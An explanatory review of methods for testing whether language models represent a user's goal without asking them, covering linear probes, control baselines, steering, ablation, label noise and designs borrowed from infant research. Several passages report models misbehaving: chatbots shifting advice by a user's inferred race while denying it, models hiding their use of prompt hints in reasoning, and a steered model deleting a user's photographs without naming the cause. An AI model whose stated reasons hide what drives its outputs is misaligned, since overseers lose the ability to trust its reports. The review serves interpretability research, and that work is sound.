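# Testing whether AI models represent their users' intentions without asking them

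## What it means to represent a user's intention, and why asking the model is not enough

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer users. Users usually have a goal, but their messages often don't spell it out. Researchers who study how models represent intentions ask whether a model forms an internal record of the goal as it reads, and whether that record shapes the reply. They investigate this by examining the model's choices, the probabilities it assigns, the help it gives and the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, rather than by relying on its own account.

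Suppose a person writes to a chatbot that their birdhouse is finished and works now. They may rarely show their work, be proud of this piece and want somebody to notice. Or they may be about to publish the design and want to hear its flaws first. The last line of the message can be the same in both cases, but a good reply to one sender is a poor reply to the other. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave pairs of such messages to six openly available models and could read the sender's wish from the internals of all six. Even so, three of the models gave unrequested feedback to roughly four in ten of the proud senders.

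Saying that those three models understood what the sender wanted could mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence. The sender's goal is *decodable* if a researcher can recover it by inspecting the model's internals. The model *uses* the goal if altering that internal information would change the model's behaviour. The model can *report* the goal if it can name it correctly when asked.

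Philosophers usually require more than decodability to call something a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: a pattern of activity in the model must carry information about some property of the input, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The last criterion helps to explain failures. A model that mistakes the proud sender for someone who wants criticism, and criticises accordingly, misrepresents the goal. A model that doesn't represent the goal at all might write the same reply by default, but it would need a different remedy.

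*Use* is the criterion that matters most here. In neuroscience, *Use and usability* (2026) argues that activity in one brain area may not count as a representation if the information never reaches the rest of the system, even if an experimenter could easily decode it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general, and sees no need for her misrepresentation criterion. The tie to a task does little harm when the representation in question is of a user's goal, since the practical question is whether the goal affects the reply at hand.

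### Activations and linear probes

Discussing decodability precisely requires a few terms. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of *layers*, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. This list is the *activation* at that layer and token, written h. The layers up to that point compute h from the message, and later layers use h and the activations of other tokens to compute a probability for each possible next token.

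A *linear probe* is a small classifier that takes h as its only input and predicts a label, such as the user's goal. With two possible goals its formula is

p(goal | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The left side is the probability that the probe assigns to one of the goals, say "wants praise", given the activation h. Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any total x to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. For more than two labels, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the totals as Wh + b, where W is a table with one row of weights per label.

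To train a probe, a researcher collects messages whose goal is known, records the activation for each, and adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels. This does not change the model. The researcher then tests the probe on messages that were not used in training.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the goal from traces of the wording in h, and its success would then reflect its own computation more than the model's. Even a linear probe can rely on telltale words, so its score is weak evidence without controls. Failure is also ambiguous, because a probe tests for one linear pattern in one place and will miss information that the model stores in another form. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations. One way to test whether the model uses what the probe finds is *steering*, which means adding a multiple of such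 a direction to h while the model runs.

### How the three claims come apart

A high probe score does not guarantee that a model uses the information the probe recovers. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested this by having gpt-oss-20b navigate a maze drawn in text, pick up a key and pass a locked door. Probes recovered facts about the maze from the model's activations, in some cases almost perfectly. Editing those activations gave the researchers only limited control over the next move, whereas transplanting written reasoning from another decision redirected it. On held-out positions, the probe placed the agent in the correct cell 34.8% of the time before the model had reasoned and only 13.1% afterwards, even though the moves fit the probe's estimate better after reasoning.

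*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) examines robot-control models that receive a verbal instruction to handle one object among several. The models tended to succeed more often on instructions whose target a probe could decode more accurately. This correlation does not show that the decodable information produced the success. Whether a model uses the information a probe can find has to be tested case by case.

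A model can also report something and then fail to act on it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but it lost 0.97 points per round relative to the best possible play, about as much as random play would. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have lost only 0.05. The researchers call the ability to predict an opponent *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to one *functional* theory of mind, and argue that neither implies the other. Okcu's group reports three cases, which they describe as illustrative, in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway.

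*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models newer than Llama-2, including GPT-5.4, in a simulated household where each agent sees only part of the house and can send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, no model solved any task in all three of its attempts, yet the models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of direct questions about what a teammate knew. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the first result counts only tasks solved in every attempt, while the second averages over attempts. When both are averaged over attempts, the gap is still wide for Gemini-Pro, which succeeded in 6.7% of attempts and answered 63.3% of the questions. But the hard tasks were generated from examples, nine in ten of which were tasks that a set of three models, including GPT-5.4, had failed. This selection makes failures of action more likely. On the standard tasks,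 Gemini-Pro was better at acting (39.2%) than at answering (27.5%). The experiment also concerns what teammates know, which is related to the user's goal but different from it.

In the opposite case, a model uses information but does not report it, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on asking. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods, in requests that hinted at the user's race, for instance by mentioning volunteer work. The recommendations shifted towards places where more people of that race study or live. When the researchers then asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the models acknowledged it at most 7.7% of the time for users who had only hinted. Race is a fact about the user rather than an intention, and these chatbots are at least two generations old, but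 the study shows that a model's representation of its user can affect its answers even when the model denies it. Written reasoning has a similar weakness. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used hints about the answer that they found in a prompt, but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

One experiment shows that the three claims need not hold together, though it concerns a state of the model and not a user. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered Qwen2.5-32B along a direction that earlier researchers had derived from descriptions of pain. A probe distinguished this condition from a similar one based on sadness with at least 98% accuracy, so the state was decodable. The state also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in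 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under the sadness direction. When asked what had changed, the model named pain in none of 2,880 trials.

### Where reports end and other responses begin

If reports can fail in this way, it matters which responses count as reports. That depends on the question, not on the format of the answer. A model asked "What does this user want?" gives a report whether it answers in a paragraph, ticks option B or gives a number from 0 to 9. Reading the model's probabilities for options A and B, instead of waiting for it to pick one, still measures a report, only more finely.

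A test avoids asking the model about a person's goal when the right response depends on that goal but doesn't require the model to describe it. The response can be verbal, such as congratulating the builder of the birdhouse without mentioning the joints, or it can be an action, such as choosing to fetch one tool rather than another.

An *explicit question* asks the model for the user's goal. An *applied question* is less direct and asks for a prediction or judgement that depends on the goal, such as "Which of these two replies would the sender be happier to get?" A model that answers an applied question correctly must have worked out the goal or found a shortcut. But the question itself prompts the model to consider the goal, and a model that answers well may never use the goal without such a prompt.

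A test can be called "non-verbal" because of what the model receives or because of what it does, but only a non-verbal response can free the test from self-report. A click, a gesture or a video of a hand reaching past one cup towards another is non-verbal input, but if the researcher then asks the model what the person wants, the answer is still a self-report. The robots in *Beyond Linear Decodability* receive their instructions in words but respond by moving an arm.

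### Self-report as a measuring instrument

The most direct evidence on how accurately models report their own states comes from *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), which compared numbers that models gave about themselves with probe readings of the same states. It tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. The researchers built probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each state, they instructed a model to answer neutral questions in one manner or its opposite, such as happy or sad, and took the difference between the average activations. Steering along these directions changed the models' replies in ways that a separate judge model could usually recognise, so the probes were measuring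 something real.

At every turn, the researchers also asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. Their main innovation was to read the probe twice, once over the reply before this question and once at the token where the model's answer begins. Earlier comparisons used only a reading taken after the question.

The ratings barely followed the model's state before the question. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings for all three rose. Even for the combinations of model and state where the reading before the question had a reliable positive link to the rating, it explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, against 13.6% for the reading after the question. The question moved the probed state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary next message. Asking about the length of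 the previous reply instead of feelings moved it just as far.

The ratings were also not specific to the state or the subject being rated. A rating matched the probe for its own state better than it matched the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations. When the researchers asked how happy or focused *the user* seemed, the answers tracked the model's ratings of itself almost as closely as its ratings of "the assistant" did. Larger models showed no stronger link between rating and earlier state.

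However, steering along a probe's direction changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings depend at least partly on the model's activations. The study is limited because it used a single wording per state and compressed versions of the models, and gave them no chance to reason before answering. The reading taken after the question may also partly reflect the number the model is about to produce, which would inflate the 13.6%.

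All this concerns a model's own states. Only part of it applies to how a model understands its user, and the numbers do not. A user's goal is a fact outside the model, and the conversation usually contains evidence about it. When asked about the goal, a model can reread the conversation and work out the right answer at that point, which it can hardly do for its own "focus". Reports about users may therefore be much more accurate than these ratings.

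The model's answers are weak evidence about representation because it may compose them after the question, in which case they need not describe anything that was in place when it wrote its earlier reply. The finding about displacement is some evidence for this concern. The ratings of the user suggest another precaution. If a model gives similar numbers for itself and for the user, the numbers may reflect the general mood of the conversation, although the two speakers' moods may also really be similar. A researcher who asks about a user's goal should therefore ask the same question about somebody else in the conversation and check that the answer changes.

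The form of the answer can also matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tampered with the computation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and asked the model whether anything had changed. It gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so the answers had an AUC of exactly 0.5, where AUC is the probability that a test scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.647, so it carried some information about the tampering that the yes-or-no answer did not.

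### The case for asking

Asking the model takes almost no work, and it can be done with commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. The answer may also include an intention that no researcher thought to list, whereas a probe can return only the labels it was trained on.

Self-reports are sometimes right, and not always by luck. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model, after training on the task, predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model that had learned from records of the first one's behaviour. It also describes work by Jack Lindsey, who inserted an activation pattern for writing in capital letters and found that the model could sometimes describe a loud, intense concept. The survey's verdict on such privileged access is "mixed". *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026)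 cites other successes, including models that stated a rule they had learned only implicitly. It also cites a finding that similarity between models explained most of the advantage a model seemed to have in judging itself.

A model's report may also be accurate without being caused by the state it describes, a concern that *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) takes from Morris and Plunkett. For this reason, the criteria that *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts from Lindsey require both that the report be accurate and that the state cause it by an internal route. A model that infers its state from something odd in its own earlier output does not meet them.

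People's reports about their own minds are not perfectly reliable either. In choice-blindness experiments, participants pick one of two options, are secretly given the other, and often explain a choice they never made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes from this literature that some unreliable reports do not make all reports equally unreliable. False feedback swayed participants most when their internal evidence was weak, which suggests that a report blends several sources. It is therefore more useful to ask what information a given report reflects and how anyone could verify it.

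When a user's goal is known from other evidence, it is easy to check whether the model reports it accurately. It is harder to show that the report draws on the same information as the model's behaviour. Training can strengthen the link between a model's internal state and its report, but so far only narrowly. Ferrara trained small add-ons to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to name the injected state, and they did so on every task held back from training. But when he tested such add-ons on states they had not been trained on, they often reported that nothing had changed.

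## What a test of intention can be checked against

A researcher who claims to have read a user's goal from a model's activations has to know what the goal actually was. This *ground truth* must come from outside the model, and there are six main sources for it. All six can be wrong, but in different ways, so a result that holds against two of them is stronger than one that holds twice against the same source.

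### Where the right answer comes from

The easiest way to get labels is to choose a goal first and then write a message to fit it. Kwon labelled the birdhouse messages this way, putting either a proud remark or a request for bluntness in front of an identical ending. This method needs no annotators. Because no real user sent the messages, the labels can't misdescribe a sender's intention, but they record only what the writer meant the text to convey, and readers may take it differently. Messages built from templates also tend to signal the goal more plainly than real ones. Kwon tried the probe on 23 messages written without a template, but wrote those too and describes the exercise as a smoke test.

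A researcher can also have a second language model play the user, with an instruction that the model under test never sees, such as "you want to learn the method, not just get the answer". This produces whole conversations in which the user reacts to the help, and the hidden instruction serves as the label. But the simulated user is itself an AI agent, and *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such agents drift from their original objective over many turns. The simulated user may also reveal its goal in its first message, or write in a way that is easier for another language model to interpret than a person's writing.

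A test can be checked against what the person does next, which is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's description. Somebody who asks about trains to Lyon and then buys a ticket probably wanted to go there. But the ticket doesn't show whether the trip is for a holiday or a job interview, and people who intend to go may give up, run out of money or change their minds. The assistant's reply may also have changed what they did. If the test uses an artificial agent instead of a person, the researcher knows which reward the agent received in training, although a badly trained agent may pursue something else.

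Saved effort is a related measure, since a helper that understands the goal should usually let the person reach it sooner. But some help, like opening every door in a building, saves effort whatever the goal is. Good help can also take more time. Molinaro's group point out that discovering a more important goal may be a good outcome even if the person then completes fewer tasks.

Independent annotators can read a message and label the sender's goal. Researchers usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kwon had annotators judge whether 60 replies contained unrequested feedback, and the two independent annotators reached a kappa of 0.70. If both had used the two labels equally often, they would have agreed on 85% of replies. Labeling goals is harder because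 the annotators, like the model, have only the message to go on. They may agree because they make the same assumptions about what a typical sender would want, and a model that follows those assumptions will score well even though it mislabels the same senders.

The user's own statement avoids that problem, but Molinaro and colleagues give several reasons not to treat it as final. People often leave out objectives that they later recognise as important. Many users start without a settled intention and work one out during the conversation. Goals also have levels. A person who asks for a summary of a report may be preparing for a meeting, which may matter because of a new project, so several different answers to "what do you want?" can all be true. A statement made before the conversation may be out of date by the end of it, and the model's reply may influence one made afterwards. It therefore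 helps to ask about the intention at the moment the person sends the message, to fix the level of detail, and to allow "I don't know yet" as an answer.

Molinaro's group favour systems that infer candidate goals and let people revise and endorse them. That seems sensible for a product, but it is a poor way to make labels for a test, because a person who sees the model's guess may adopt it.

### What faulty labels do to a score

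Suppose each user in a study has one of two goals, and the researcher uses the goal each user states as the label. If the stated goal matches the real one for 85% of users, a probe that always finds the real goal will agree with the labels 85% of the time, and all of its apparent errors will be errors in the labels.

A probe that finds the real goal 90% of the time can agree with the label in two ways. Both may be right, which happens in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases if their errors are independent. Or both may be wrong, and since there are only two goals, they then name the same wrong one, which happens in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of cases. The probe's score is the sum, 78%. More generally, if a is the probe's real accuracy and q is the accuracy of the labels, the measured score s is

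s = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

A researcher who can estimate q, perhaps by interviewing a small sample of users at length, can solve for a = (s + q − 1)/(2q − 1). For the probe above, a = 0.63/0.70 = 0.90.

The correction fails if the errors are not independent, and often they won't be. A user who misdescribes a goal to the researcher may have misdescribed it in the message too, and so misled the probe in the same direction. The 90% probe scores 95% if all its errors fall on users with wrong labels, and 75% if none do. With independent errors, no probe could score above 85%. A higher score should worry the researcher, since it shows that the probe and the labels share mistakes, probably because the probe has learned what people say they want.

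### Reading an AUC

Accuracy also depends on the cutoff score the researcher chooses to separate "wants praise" from "wants criticism". AUC needs no cutoff because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives three proud senders scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for "wants praise", and gives two senders who want criticism 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a proud sender with one who wants criticism. The proud sender has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half.

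AUC doesn't change with the proportion of positive cases, which makes it easy to compare across datasets but hides how a test would perform when positives are rare. For example, a test might catch 90% of users with some unusual goal and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. If one user in 1,000 has the goal, then among 100,000 users the test would flag 90 correctly and 4,995 wrongly, even though its AUC would look excellent.

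An AUC of 1.0 doesn't establish what a probe's score measures. Klein (2026) gives an example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if the sender wants praise and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if the message is warm in tone and 0 otherwise. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives senders who want praise 1 or 1.5 and the others 0 or 0.5, so both probes rank every sender who wants praise above every sender who doesn't. Both have an AUC of 1.0, but the second probe's score changes when only the tone changes.

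### Checks on a probe

Several checks can narrow down what a good score means, and each rules out a particular wrong conclusion. They work best in combination.

A *surface baseline* is a classifier that gets the same labels as the probe but sees only the raw text, such as a count of the words in each message. If it scores as well as the probe, the researcher can't conclude that the model worked out the goal, because the wording alone could explain the probe's score. When Kwon deliberately used wording that revealed the answer, the probe was perfect at every layer tested, even the earliest, where a model has done little processing. The baseline should use all the information an outsider would have. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe could recover information about a decision that a model was about to make. Seven features of the text combined with the model's observed choice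 reached a paired accuracy of 0.195, against 0.020 for the probe. Comparing the probe only with chance would not have shown this. A baseline can also be too strong to be informative, because a classifier that reads text well enough will infer the goal from the message too. If the probe only matches such a baseline, that doesn't show that the model failed to infer the goal.

The trained network also needs a baseline, such as the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper describes probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using activations from BERT, an early language model, and from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes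 on every layer of the real model were much more accurate than guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies, although those on the later layers were starting to score higher. Comparing against a random network keeps researchers from attributing to training what any network with the same architecture would pass along from its input.

*Shuffled labels* guard against overfitting. An activation may contain thousands of numbers while the study has only a hundred or so messages, so a classifier can easily fit patterns that are due to chance. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, trains and tests a probe exactly as before, and repeats this many times. The resulting scores show how well the procedure does when the labels have no real connection to the activations. In Kwon's study of 120 messages, the best shuffled score at one layer was 0.61, so a real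 score of 0.60 there would not have been evidence of a real pattern. *Dead Salmons* gives the p-value as (1 + k)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and k is the number that scored at least as well as the real labels. Kwon's ten shuffles could not give a p-value below 1/11, about 0.09, but the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones by so much that this limit hardly matters.

A *control task* tests whether the probe could have memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced it for probes that label each word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. Unlike shuffled labels, these repeat from training to test, so a probe can do well by recognising words and remembering their labels. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy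 on the control task. On activations from ELMo, another early model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer of computation scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the more complex probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe is better able to memorise the answers.

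A user's goal belongs to a whole message, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond single words. One way is to attach the random labels to whatever the probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies states taken from different positions in a chain of reasoning. Position is the obvious shortcut for a probe there, so the paper gives all states at the same position the same random label. For the birdhouse messages, a researcher could randomly label each object "praise" or "criticism" and test whether the probe learns those labels, such as "praise" for birdhouses and "criticism" for short stories.

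*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own method appeared the least selective of those it compared when measured with control tasks, and the most selective by another measure. It questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a random task. The model's activations do record which word is present, and the control task needs little else. There is also no agreed threshold for selectivity. Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, an unsigned guide to methods, takes selectivity above 0.3 as a sign of genuine structure, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe doesn't reach that threshold with its default settings.

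*Held-out phrasings* test whether a probe has found the goal or only some favourite phrases. If a researcher splits messages at random, near-copies of the same sentence end up in both the training and the test set, and the probe can succeed by recognising them. Kwon wrote eight versions of each goal, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, and repeated this so that each version was held out once. Word counts did no better than chance on this test. Holding out a whole dataset is stricter, because one author's messages share writing habits even when the wording changes.

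*Matched stimuli* are pairs of messages that differ only in the goal. Kwon's pairs end identically, so the activation at the end of the message can differ only because of something earlier. But the requests for criticism contained an instruction ("be blunt") while the proud messages did not, and the probe might have been detecting instructions. Kwon therefore wrote another set in which both senders made an explicit request. The probe might also have been detecting warmth, so Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for both goals, trained the probe on one tone and tested it on the other. Each match rules out only one rival explanation. Some goals can't be matched at all because, as Kwon observes, people can hardly ask to vent without using the words of someone venting.

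Klein measured how much an unmatched attribute can distort a probe's scores. One experiment trained probes to detect a customer's opinion of the service from restaurant reviews, 90% of which expressed a matching opinion of the food. Among the probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing only the food opinion moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. When the two opinions were unrelated in training, most of the systematic effect disappeared. Klein advises choosing among accurate probes by testing them on cases where the two attributes conflict. For intentions, that would mean warm messages from people who want criticism and cool ones from people who want praise. The study covers opinions and occupations rather than goals, and the two language models that vetted its edited texts had only poor to moderate agreement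 with each other. But when one person writes all the training messages, they can easily create the kind of correlation Klein warns about by accident.

### Changing the activations

A probe that passes all these checks shows only that the goal can be decoded from the model's activations. To test whether the model uses the goal, researchers change the activations and check whether the reply changes. The three common methods are steering, ablation and swapping.

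Steering replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is a direction, such as the probe's weights, and α sets how hard to push and which way. The researcher lets the model finish its computation from h' and counts how often the reply changes as predicted. A push towards "wants praise" should reduce unrequested feedback, a push the other way should increase it, and larger pushes should have larger effects. The probe's own reading is no evidence here. If v is the probe's weights, adding it changes that reading by definition, so only the model's behaviour counts.

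A large push in almost any direction can disturb a model, so a change in behaviour isn't enough to show that a direction represents the sender's intention. If the push makes replies shorter or vaguer, fewer will contain unrequested feedback, for reasons unrelated to the sender. The researcher therefore repeats the experiment with random directions of the same length. Kwon steered towards each goal in turn on 24 messages and took the difference in the number of replies with feedback. On one model the learned direction gave a difference of 14, and the largest among 48 random directions was 13. That is significant (p = 1/49, about 0.02), but a difference of 14 would have looked much stronger without the control. For another pair of goals, wanting sympathy and wanting solutions, a random direction gave a difference of 19 on one model and the learned direction gave 6, which Kwon reports as a failure.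 The researcher must also check that the text still makes sense, and should choose the layer and α using different messages from those in the final count.

Ablation removes information from a model's activations. To ablate a direction v of length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along v, giving h' = h − (v·h)v. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used a similar method to remove grammatical properties from BERT's activations. They found that how accurately a probe could detect a property did not predict how much BERT's word predictions depended on it.

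In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a single probe affect a model's answers. The probe used Gemma-2-9B's activations to predict whether statements were true while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "true" or "false". The researchers split the activations into thousands of simpler components, called features, with a sparse autoencoder. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of answers, while removing 16 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. Removing random features flipped 1%, but this is a weak baseline because most such features are inactive on any given input. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. So a probe can mix information the model uses with information it doesn't, and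 the probe's weights alone don't show which is which.

Swapping takes an activation from one message and inserts it while the model processes another. If the model processes the proud sender's message with the activation from the critical sender's message and starts listing flaws, something in that activation carries the difference. Swapping has the advantage of inserting values the model really produces. Because swapping the whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two messages, matched pairs matter here too. A researcher can swap only the part along one direction, but *Dead Salmons* warns that such narrow swaps can work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

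Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, offer a way to check the intervention itself. They train separate probes to measure whether an edit has fully changed the intended property (completeness) and whether it has left other properties alone (selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's). In tests on BERT with singular and plural subjects, every method showed a tradeoff between the two. Methods that erased a property were far less reliable than methods that changed it to its opposite value. This is a reason to prefer changing "wants praise" to "wants criticism" over deleting the goal.

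An intervention can have no effect even when the model uses the information. The model may hold the goal in more than one place, so that other pathways compensate for the edit. The edit may also be incomplete, or use the wrong direction or layer. Kwon's first attempt, which used the difference between average activations at the layer where the probe was most accurate, did not steer the model, but a different direction at a later layer did. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a model in which probes were perfectly accurate across a wide range of early layers, while intervention had its largest effect at one of them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a condition borrowed from behavioural economics could be read from a Gemma model's activations but not used to steer it, and leaves open whether this is specific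 to that model or to tasks with numerical answers.

The measure of behaviour may also be too coarse. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. A model scores two possible answers. The first always gets 0, and the second gets −2 or −1 depending on some fact. The model picks the first answer either way, but the probability of the second rises from about 12% to 27% when its score goes from −2 to −1. Someone who recorded only the chosen answer would wrongly conclude that the fact had no effect on the model's output.

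### Does a probe describe the model or itself?

The oldest objection to probing, and a more fundamental problem than these errors, is that the probe itself may work out the goal. Its success would then show only that the goal can be inferred from the text, not that the model represents it.

One reply is to use a simple probe and report its selectivity. Another is to measure how much data and complexity the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does this by measuring how many bits it would take to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule scores worse, even if it ends up accurate. A third reply is to compare layers or models using the same kind of probe. If the goal is harder to read in early layers than in later ones, as in Kwon's held-out tests, the difference is hard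 to attribute to the probe, because the model's computation changed between those layers. Accuracy alone can mislead in such comparisons. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because the first makes individual words easier to identify.

Some researchers dispute that probes should be weak. Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes between information being present and being linearly decodable, and cites a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. The disagreement is partly because some researchers are asking how much information is present, while others are asking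 how easily it can be accessed. Ease of access seems more relevant to a user's goal, since later layers have only limited computation left to act on it.

These replies deal with the probe's contribution, but the model can also carry information it doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet probes still recovered it from the networks about 80% of the time on new sentences, against 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. In a related experiment on the full training data, probes recovered tense only 60% to 63% of the time from networks that started with random word vectors. A chatbot starts with far more information, since it has already learned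 from a vast amount of text written by people with goals of their own.

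## Tests adapted from research on infants and animals

Babies and apes can't tell anyone what they think another person wants, so psychologists have spent decades testing their understanding of goals without asking them. The tests record how long a baby looks at an event, what a toddler does with an object after watching an adult fail with it, or how a chimpanzee reacts when someone doesn't hand over food. AI researchers have since adapted some of these designs for models, though some of the adapted tests still ask the model about the goal.

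### Looking time

Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In 1998 Amanda Woodward used this to find out what babies learn from watching somebody reach. Each baby watched an arm reach repeatedly for one of two toys on a small stage, such as a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Once the baby lost interest, the toys were swapped. The arm then either followed its old path to the left, where the bear now sat, or took a new path to the ball.

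Babies should look longer at the new path if they have learned only where the arm goes, but longer at the reach for the bear if they have learned what the arm is reaching for. According to the summary in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), babies of 5 and 9 months looked longer at the reach for the bear, although that movement was more like the ones they had seen before. Nine-month-olds who saw an inanimate object, rather than an arm, approach the toys did not show this pattern.

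Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe the same design with agents that pick up the object or approach it with their whole body. Many laboratories have reproduced the basic finding, which is encouraging. But researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, so one large study with a method fixed in advance is better evidence than many small studies with the same total number of babies.

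The effect depends on age. Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for and pick up objects without help, look at both outcomes for the same amount of time. This could mean babies learn what reaching is for by doing it. However, *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches in the absence* (Woo, 2023) reports that infants can infer the goal of a reach without having reached for things themselves.

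Infants find it harder to infer the goal of an action when it involves an intermediate step. If somebody opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants infer that the person wants the toy, but younger infants don't. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports that babies of 5 to 10 months can infer the goal of a direct reach, and that by 12 months they understand that somebody who pulls a cloth may want the toy lying on it. Many requests to a chatbot also describe an intermediate step rather than the goal. For example, a person who asks how to empty a folder may only want to free up disk space.

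Looking time can also show whether babies expect people to pursue goals efficiently. Gandhi's group describe a 1995 experiment in which 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Babies were surprised if the small circle kept making the familiar jump, but not if it took a straight path they had never seen. If an agent had wasted effort from the start, babies formed no expectation about what it would do next.

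### Failed actions

A baby who sees an action succeed might identify its goal from the outcome alone, without attributing an intention to anyone. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, ruled this out by showing children failed attempts.

Forty children aged 18 months took part, in four groups of ten. The five objects were built for the study so that no child could have played with them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard, and another was a box with a buzzer that sounded when somebody pressed a button with a stick. One group saw an adult do the intended act with each object three times. A second group saw him try and fail three times. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell, then the other, then the first again, and the stick missed the button to the left, to the right and above. He didn't mention failing or show it on his face. The two control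 groups saw neither the act nor an attempt at it. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

The children who had seen only failed attempts did what the adult had been trying to do. They can't have copied the act, because they had never seen it, and the control groups show how often children would discover it by playing with the object. In a second experiment, a mechanical device traced the same movements as the adult's hand. Children who watched the device did not then perform the acts.

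A test of an AI model should keep two features of this design. The experimenter knows the right answer because he chose the goal before pretending to fail, and the child has to produce the intended act rather than choose it from a list.

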